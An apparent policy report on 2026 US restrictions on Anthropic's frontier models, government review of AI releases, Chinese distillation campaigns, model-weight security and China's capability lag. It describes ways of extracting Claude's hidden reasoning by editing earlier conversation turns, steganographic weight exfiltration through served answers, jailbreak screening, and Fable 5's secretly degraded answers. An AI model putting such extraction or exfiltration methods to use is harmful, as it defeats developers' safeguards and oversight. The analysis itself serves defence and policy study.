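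This time Lutnick's exemption also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic, so nobody had to check employees' nationality. But Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), and Fable remained under the original order. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day.

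By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. That was at least partly right, because Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

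It is unclear how much the classifier improved security. When it blocks a request, the system passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, one of the eight models that had reproduced Fable's demonstration. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse some of these requests. Still, Anthropic's evidence suggests that the main effect was to move a borderline task from one capable model to another.

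The company's promises to the government may have mattered more. It promised to give officials early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help with the testing. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, show it threat reports before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research.

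Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's discovery would probably score low on the first, since weaker models could do the same, and high on the last, since news coverage had included the prompt. With such a scale, the two sides could have argued on 12 June about these specific criteria rather than whether the problem was "serious", but they would still have had to decide what score justifies taking a model off the market.

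Nobody outside the talks knows which of these changes persuaded the officials. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) says this was unclear on the day, and in his announcement Lutnick referred only to the bureau's evaluation of the risks the models "now" presented. He did write that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although no American law requires AI models to be approved before release.

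The government also kept some influence over access after its order ended. From 30 June, Anthropic needed no licence to give Mythos 5 to a British hospital or a Japanese bank, but it said that day that it was still coordinating with the government on extending access to its other partners in the United States and abroad.

### OpenAI's turn

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House approached OpenAI about its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch.

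OpenAI agreed. The first customers were around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI publicly described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case (TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026)). The company also complained that such reviews were not sustainable. About two weeks later, it announced that everyone would get the model on 9 July.

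When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as the administration lifting its restrictions, a White House official objected. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is legally correct, since the review under the June executive order is voluntary. But OpenAI received its request within two weeks of a competitor losing its two best models in an evening, so declining would have been risky.

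Kessler was more candid than the White House about the pressure on developers to take part in the review. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward if the review was voluntary, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. That threat makes the review voluntary only in a limited sense.

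On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which companies and other organisations got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter. According to the summary in Constantin (2026), *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle. Quartz (2026) reads the report more cautiously, as describing a body that would have this authority once it was running. The White House again said that participation was voluntary. The report is plausible because both companies had already released models to lists that officials had approved, but two anonymous sources can't show how often officials turned a customer down.

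In early August, the big developers agreed at the White House to a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The administration decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) lists the undisclosed details, including which models the framework covers, its thresholds, and which "trusted partners" get early access. An organisation in Warsaw that was left out would have no published rule explaining why.

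There is little evidence of how much influence officials had over AI releases and access in the autumn. They still had a say over the most dangerous uses because they helped review applications for Anthropic's highest level of cyber access. OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-6 Cyber is weaker evidence of their influence, because the company did not attribute it to a request from Washington. Nothing comparable to the June order has come to light since, but the framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether officials quietly delayed or changed a release.

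### Fast, but not selective

Two things made the shutdown quick. Commerce used an is-informed letter, a private notice that does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications. Kessler confirmed that no interagency review took place. Anthropic also still held the weights, so it could switch the models off.

The speed also depended on the threat of penalties. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. The company thought the order was wrong but obeyed it within hours. It is still unknown what would happen if a developer kept its service running and went to court instead.

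The government could stop access in an evening, but not for foreigners alone, because Anthropic didn't know which users were foreign. The 26 June list worked because it named organisations, which a developer can check, and exempted their employees. A list can handle 100 banks, software firms and agencies, or perhaps a few thousand, but it would not work for a consumer product.

An order aimed only at China and Russia would have been easier to carry out, and Anthropic already refused customers from both. Barring all foreign users would also have covered a Chinese agent using a false German identity, but that agent could probably have posed as an American instead and kept access, even if Anthropic had been able to enforce the order as intended. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, calling the order "simply cartoonish".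 Ball thought its breadth absurd from an administration that favoured selling advanced AI chips to China.

The government's rules never treated allies differently from adversaries in June. The first order barred both Britain and China, the list of 26 June included only US institutions, and there were no controls after 30 June. Anthropic's terms of service kept Chinese customers out both before the order and after the controls ended.

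The government came closest to choosing which foreign customers could have access in the weeks before the order, when it approved the 111 Glasswing organisations and then asked Anthropic to drop a telecommunications company. Anthropic cut off that company, and the other customers kept their access. The White House says it had threatened export controls, while a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic acted without any such threat.

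## Copying a model through its answers, and stealing its weights

On 12 June Anthropic ended everyone's use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours, but it couldn't take back the answers Fable had already given, and it couldn't have switched off a stolen copy of the weights. The strategy therefore also assumes that outsiders cannot soon copy or steal a model. A thief who gets the weights has the model itself. Training another model on its answers produces an imperfect imitation but requires only accounts, and Anthropic says several Chinese companies have done this on a very large scale.

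### Training one model on another's answers

A developer copying a stronger model usually starts with its own model, which has already learned language and a lot of general knowledge from ordinary text. The developer writes prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as fixing software bugs, sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers. It then throws out the bad answers and trains its own model to give the remaining ones to the same prompts. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the developer's model the student.

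The training tries to make this number as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p_θ(yᵢₜ | xᵢ, hᵢₜ)

Here θ stands for the student's weights and N for the number of saved answers. The i-th prompt is xᵢ, the t-th token of the teacher's answer to it is yᵢₜ, and hᵢₜ is the part of the answer before that token. Given xᵢ and hᵢₜ, the student assigns the teacher's next token a probability of p_θ. The formula adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all tokens and answers. A token adds 1.61 to the sum if the student gives it a probability of 0.2, but only 0.22 if the probability is 0.8. Training adjusts θ to reduce the sum, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

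Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to every token it did not choose, which contain more information than the text alone. Someone copying a model through an API must rely mostly on the text.

### What the student learns

A model trained on another model's answers easily picks up their tone and format. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style more than its ability, and improved little on subjects those answers did not cover. Someone who starts with a weak model can therefore end up with one that sounds like Claude but is wrong much more often.

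Ability transfers better when the teacher model writes out its reasoning. In its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples made with R1. The trained model correctly answered 72.6% of the questions in a mathematics competition. The same starting model reached 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead, without R1's examples. Anyone could read R1's reasoning, so the result shows what a copyist can gain when the teacher's developer leaves that reasoning visible.

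American developers now hide most of the long chain of reasoning that their best models write before answering, and customers typically see a summary or nothing. Anthropic tested how much this matters by training student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026), a student trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. The second student did clearly worse but was still a capable programmer. Without the students' scores before training, we can't tell how much of their skill came from Claude.

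Copying a model's answers also misses most of what the model learned through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task many times and the developer strengthens whatever led to success. Saved answers show only the result of that training. A student model trained on them will make mistakes that Claude would not have made, and the answers contain few examples of how to recover from those mistakes. This matters most in long tasks, where one early error can spoil hours of work.

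But a copyist can also use the teacher model to help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek asking Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could be used to train another model. Other copyists asked for tens of thousands of new tasks to train their models on. The copyist still has to run the reinforcement learning on its own chips.

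Anthropic's safeguards mostly do not carry over to a model trained on its models' answers. Whoever trains the copy can first delete every refusal from the saved answers, and the copy does not include Anthropic's filters.

### The campaigns that Anthropic and others describe

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations on 23 February 2026. It said three Chinese companies had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It did not say how many accounts each company had used.

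| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | What it was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Under 1% | Reasoning, grading, and harmless-sounding answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About a fifth | Coding, data analysis, vision and the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly four-fifths | Coding and the use of tools |

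DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which partly makes up for the real reasoning being hidden. The requests about dissidents and party leaders were probably meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other American companies had seen. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The records are not public, so outsiders must largely trust Anthropic's account. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within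 24 hours.

OpenAI made a similar complaint that month. According to Just Security, the company told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. Just Security counts three leading American developers that disclosed such campaigns in February.

The largest accusation is against Alibaba. In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic said that people connected to Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), which revealed the letter, said Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports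 that Anthropic's figures were much higher by September. The daily averages below use those figures.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
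| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total covers part of the same period as the June letter, so the two figures overlap. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or over 800 per account, and collected answers from Anthropic's Opus models. CyberScoop also reports that Anthropic claims Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. That would give a copyist free, realistic prompts, and the traffic would look much like ordinary use.

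The US government backed the companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memo on distillation, which Fudan University (2026) interprets as a response to the American companies' complaints. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the civilian cyber defence agency CISA and the FBI published a joint warning about Chinese distillation of American models. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu) of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. This gives the accusation against Alibaba some support from outside Anthropic, but the agencies do not say how much of their evidence came from the American companies.

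China's Commerce Ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound". According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States* (2026), an earlier ministry statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3 and American threats of sanctions flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation is common in both countries. The second argument is true, since American companies routinely distil their own models, but it doesn't answer the charge about false accounts.

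Some critics think Anthropic is badly placed to complain. Fortune (2026) discussed the February accusations alongside Anthropic's own settlement with copyright holders whose work it had used for training. The settlement may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it doesn't change whether its models' answers help rivals catch up.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying

The three agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The companies pay for Claude's answers and go to great trouble to get them, which shows that they value the answers but not how much the answers improve their models. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, and no outsider can do this with Alibaba's or Moonshot's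 models.

Counting exchanges probably also overstates the amount of training data. The agencies say that MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code to write and analyse its own software. That helps a rival by making its programmers faster, even if none of the answers are used for training. Some of the customer requests may also have been forwarded to serve customers.

If each of the 16 million exchanges in the February account had 2,000 tokens, they would total about 32 billion tokens. That is only a fraction of a percent of the trillions used in the first, general stage of training a frontier model. But the later stages, which turn a general model into a good programmer or assistant, use far less data. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were enough to transform the Alibaba model. By that measure, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek look modest, and MiniMax's 13 million are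 plenty.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert argues that a company without a full training process for some skill can improve massively by quickly copying from the leading model in that area. But Lambert thinks most distillation is fairly harmless, because companies mainly use another model to clean up and refine data they already have, and several APIs could do that job. A Chinese company that lost access to Claude could do this work with another model, perhaps a bit less well.

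Some release dates also limit how much copying can explain. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June shutdown, Fable had been publicly available for less than three weeks when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Training a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes months, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stages of training. Moonshot could have started copying from older Claude models much earlier.

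Some of the agencies' details about DeepSeek can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, and R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. DeepSeek later released updated versions of R1 and V3, which may explain part of the confusion. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, so anyone could copy from it without an OpenAI account. These problems are a reason not to treat the document as a careful measurement, though they don't refute the main accusation.

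Anthropic argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that chip controls have failed, when that progress depends in significant part on American models. It also argues that copying at scale takes advanced chips. The first point is plausible. The second needs a qualification, because Claude's answers come from chips that Anthropic pays for. A Chinese company short of processors can buy the output of someone else's chips and save its own for training. Distillation therefore weakens chip controls, though it doesn't make chips unnecessary.

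Copying has clearly helped with coding and tool use, the skills the campaigns focused on, and has probably saved the companies months of work there. It is much less clear that they needed copying to build competitive models.

The next year should be a better test of whether copying is the core of Chinese development, because Anthropic strengthened its defences in the late summer and autumn of 2026. If it is, Chinese models should fall further behind. On 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier, but its makers could have collected their data before the new defences took effect.

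Copying shortens the head start mainly by speeding up rivals. A copyist rarely matches the original model from its answers alone, but it can reach that level sooner by combining them with its own research. Restricted models such as Mythos are better protected, because nobody can quietly collect 100 million answers from a model that only a few hundred organisations have. But Anthropic warned in its June letter that copying would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, even though the campaign had collected answers from the public Opus models.

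### Making copying harder

A single request meant to copy a model often looks innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which many honest customers might also write. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods and send requests at coordinated times.

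The three agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for personal subscriptions that produce as much traffic as a company. Volume limits make these accounts less useful, but copyists respond by spreading their work across more accounts, cloud companies and resellers. A developer that sees only part of this traffic may miss the pattern, so the agencies also want developers and cloud companies to share what they find.

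Anthropic's newer defences mainly hide Claude's reasoning. During a long conversation, this reasoning travels back and forth in encrypted form so that Claude can continue where it stopped. Anthropic says people trying to copy Claude found that they could change an earlier part of the conversation and get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 can't edit the conversation in this way on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Older models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones.

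Another layer is a classifier that screens for attempts to extract the reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate classifiers block, including harmless ones blocked by mistake.

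According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that these methods cut the data that copyists collect by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same range as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted. Anthropic can only measure the copying it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. A 90% cut would also still leave about 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, nearly as many as all three companies had together in the February account, while a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million.

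These defences cost money. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt, and says it gave up meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. Some honest developers also had to rewrite their software because of the new rules on editing conversations. Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic worries that doing nothing is easier for an AI company, since copyists are paying customers, and that copyists will move to whichever company defends itself least. One careful company therefore can't protect the American lead alone.

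Export law gives developers little help because current controls do not cover unauthorised distillation (Fortune, 2026). Representative Mike Lawler presented the Alibaba case as a reason to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The act could add legal penalties to what is now mostly a breach of contract, but it would not make it easier to find a company in Hangzhou that uses a false name.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

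A developer can also give a suspected copyist worse answers without saying so. The copyist then wastes money training on bad data instead of switching to another account, as it would after a visible refusal. The three agencies recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspects. They also report that Chinese companies run sophisticated checks on the quality of what they collect, so the altered responses would have to pass those checks. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would probably never find out that its answers had been made worse.

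Anthropic had tried something close to this in June. The first version of its system card for Fable 5, the technical document published with the model, said that hidden safeguards would make Claude less effective at helping people build frontier language models. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes the passage. To do this, Anthropic might rewrite the user's prompt, steer the model's internal calculations or make small changes to its weights. It expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

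These hidden limits applied to people working on rival models, whether or not they were copying Claude. When Fable detected attempted distillation, the user could see that an older model had taken over. The original document said the hidden limits would not involve a switch to another model, although The Next Web (2026) described them as a quiet switch to Opus 4.8.

AI researchers were furious, because someone designing AI chips could get a deliberately poor answer and blame their own idea. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026), accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters on cybersecurity and biology, even if they were frustrating, but called the hidden limits "the damaging part". Within two days Anthropic gave in, telling Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize," as Willison recounts. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026)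 says that such requests now visibly go to an Opus model. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which Willison would have liked it to drop.

The episode shows that secretly degrading a model's answers undermines trust beyond the few people it affects. Once customers know a developer is willing to do it, any of them can wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate. A foreign ministry that already worries about depending on an American model would have more reason than most to wonder.

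### Protecting the weights

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a report in 2024 on how to secure model weights. It defines five security levels, which many people in the field now use. Each level describes the attackers a developer could probably stop. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues summarise the levels as follows in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

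| Level | What the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Most professional criminals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading hacking institutions |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the best of those institutions |

A developer that only wants to keep its weights from criminals could aim for level 3. Under this strategy, developers also have to keep them from China, whose intelligence services are among the most capable in the world, so they need level 4, and probably level 5 for a model that Beijing badly wants.

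Anthropic does not claim to have reached that point. It protects Mythos 5 under its own ASL-3 standard, and it acknowledges in the system card that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting at the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic adds that it doesn't think such states are currently prioritizing these attempts, or that the risk is higher than for other models on the market. That is only mildly reassuring for the strategy, since a state's priorities could change as soon as the United States cut off every other way to get the model.

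Stealing weights is hard partly because the files are so large. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, and a sudden transfer of that size is easy to notice. But a server that answers customers sends out a lot of data all day. Rinberg and colleagues studied an attacker who controls such a server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers.

Their defence relies on being able to reproduce a model's answers. The software picks each token using a random number, and anyone who has that number and the model can repeat the calculation and get nearly the same answer. A separate, well-protected computer does this to check whether the model would really have produced the answers being sent out. Differences between chips cause small variations in the answers, and an attacker who wants to avoid detection has to hide the stolen data within those variations. In tests on a model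 with 30 billion weights, the method limited hidden data to under 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a system that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

A delay that long could be nearly as good as preventing the theft, because by the time the thief had the last piece of the weights, anyone might be able to download a model as good. The tests used fairly small models, though, and the method protects against only one way of stealing weights. It doesn't help against someone who copies a backup or breaks into the systems where the developer trains its models.

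Insider theft is hard to prevent because engineers need some access to the weights to train and run the model. An employee may steal them for money, out of conviction, or under threats against relatives abroad. A developer can reduce the risk by giving fewer people access to the weights and requiring two people to approve any copying, but these measures slow down research.

In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. Even if the accusation is true, recorded conversations might reveal plans or training methods but not the weights.

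An intrusion at Anthropic the same month also did not reach its models. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. A company normally protects its weights much better than its payroll, so the case is weak evidence about how safe the weights are, but better evidence that attackers can get into a careful company through its suppliers, as the unauthorised users of Mythos Preview reportedly did in April.

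Sharing a model with allies can add to these risks, depending on where it runs. Serving a user in Tokyo from Virginia creates no new copy of the weights. But many governments and banks want their data to stay in their own country, which requires the developer to put a copy of the weights there. If each site had a 1% chance of having its weights stolen in a year, independently of the others, 20 sites would have about an 18% chance of at least one theft. In practice the risks aren't independent, because the sites share software and a single flaw could expose them all, but each new site still adds risk through its own staff, guards and local intelligence service.

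The host country's laws and its relations with China also matter. The US government can ask an ally to vet the people who work at a data centre, but it can't easily investigate them itself, and the host country's courts or government might demand access to the machines. The developer could reduce the danger by serving its strongest models only from the United States and placing weaker ones abroad, but allies would then have to send their data out of the country to use the best model.

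## Rival developers and open-weight models

Even if nobody copies or steals an American model, its head start ends when a rival trains an equal one. The strategy's fourth premise is that this won't happen soon. Estimates published in 2026 put Chinese developers from a couple of weeks to about eight months behind, and much of the disagreement comes from what people measured and when.

### How to measure a lag

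Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the lag grows by a day every day until the rival releases something better, and then it drops suddenly. Measuring it the morning after a big Chinese release will give a much shorter lag than measuring it two months later.

The rival's model also rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one, so the measured lag depends on which American model it is compared with. Suppose American models score 150 in January and 154 in May, and a Chinese model scores 152 in October. The lag is nine months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model beats, and five months if measured from the May model, which still scores higher. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and compare the lines.

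Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch calculated the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

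Epoch used a generous standard for deciding when an open-weight model had caught up. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted the model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. But the plausible ranges for the two scores overlap heavily, so a test that allows for uncertainty could find no clear difference between them.

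On the same index, the best open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the lag can also be estimated at about seven months.

Those 8 points are about 5% of GPT-5.5's score, so a seven-month gap can look small as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a 2.7% gap between the two countries' best models, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%. Neither percentage measures how long a Chinese developer would need to close the gap.

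### The estimates for 2026

*The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, which Ferren wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, cited estimates that China's leading models were roughly three to eight months behind. Most of the year's more careful measurements fall in that range. In the spring, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, estimated that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

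CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a stronger Chinese model, released on 16 June. It found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and that its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

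| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, on many benchmarks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, on many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
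| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, in hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier, on one index | 93 days |

Raschka's figure is the newest and the shortest, but it uses a different index, so it doesn't mean the lag has halved since the spring. Like Epoch's figures, it counts only public releases.

Developers can also raise a model's score on a public benchmark more than its general ability by training on similar tasks or on the questions themselves. This is harder with a test they have never seen. CAISI gave several models both SWE-bench Verified, the public test of fixing real software bugs, and PortBench, a private test of rewriting a program in a different programming language.

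| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The two tests involve different work, so exposure to the public questions may not explain the whole difference. But *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open-weight models roughly four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

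Rankings based on people's preferences can produce yet another result. The evaluation company Arena shows users two answers without naming the models and asks which is better. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Appearance matters a lot in that work, and someone choosing between two web pages may not notice a security flaw in the code.

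Kimi K3 appeared five weeks after Fable 5, so anyone who judged the two equal could conclude that the lag had almost disappeared. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that "China has caught up in frontier AI". The article also reports that Kimi K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a broader index. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks the model did better on benchmarks than in practice, and notes that its unofficial score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

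A model can be very useful without equalling the leader. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Usefulness matters most for American leverage, because a bank in São Paulo that wants its old software rewritten needs a model that can do the job and may not care that a better one exists.

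To measure delay, the lag should be counted from the day permitted users first get a capability, which may be well before the public does. Selected defenders had access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, about two months before Anthropic released a model of that class to everyone. Epoch warns that its estimate may understate the gap because leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. Chinese companies may also hold models back, though so far they have published strong ones quickly.

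Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would match Fable 5 by March 2027, treating a score of at least 160 on Epoch's index as a match. That would put China at most about nine months behind Fable. In April, Sentinel's forecasters had expected an open-weight model to equal Mythos on 15 December 2026 on average, but their range ran from May 2026 to May 2028.

### Testing Kimi K3's hacking ability

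AI's hacking ability prompted the June order, and governments have described Kimi K3's hacking ability in more detail than that of any other rival model. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together within a week of its release on 16 July, before Moonshot had published the weights. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well AI models can exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, such as crashing the program, reading its memory or taking control of which instructions it runs. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's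 machine.

The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
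| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
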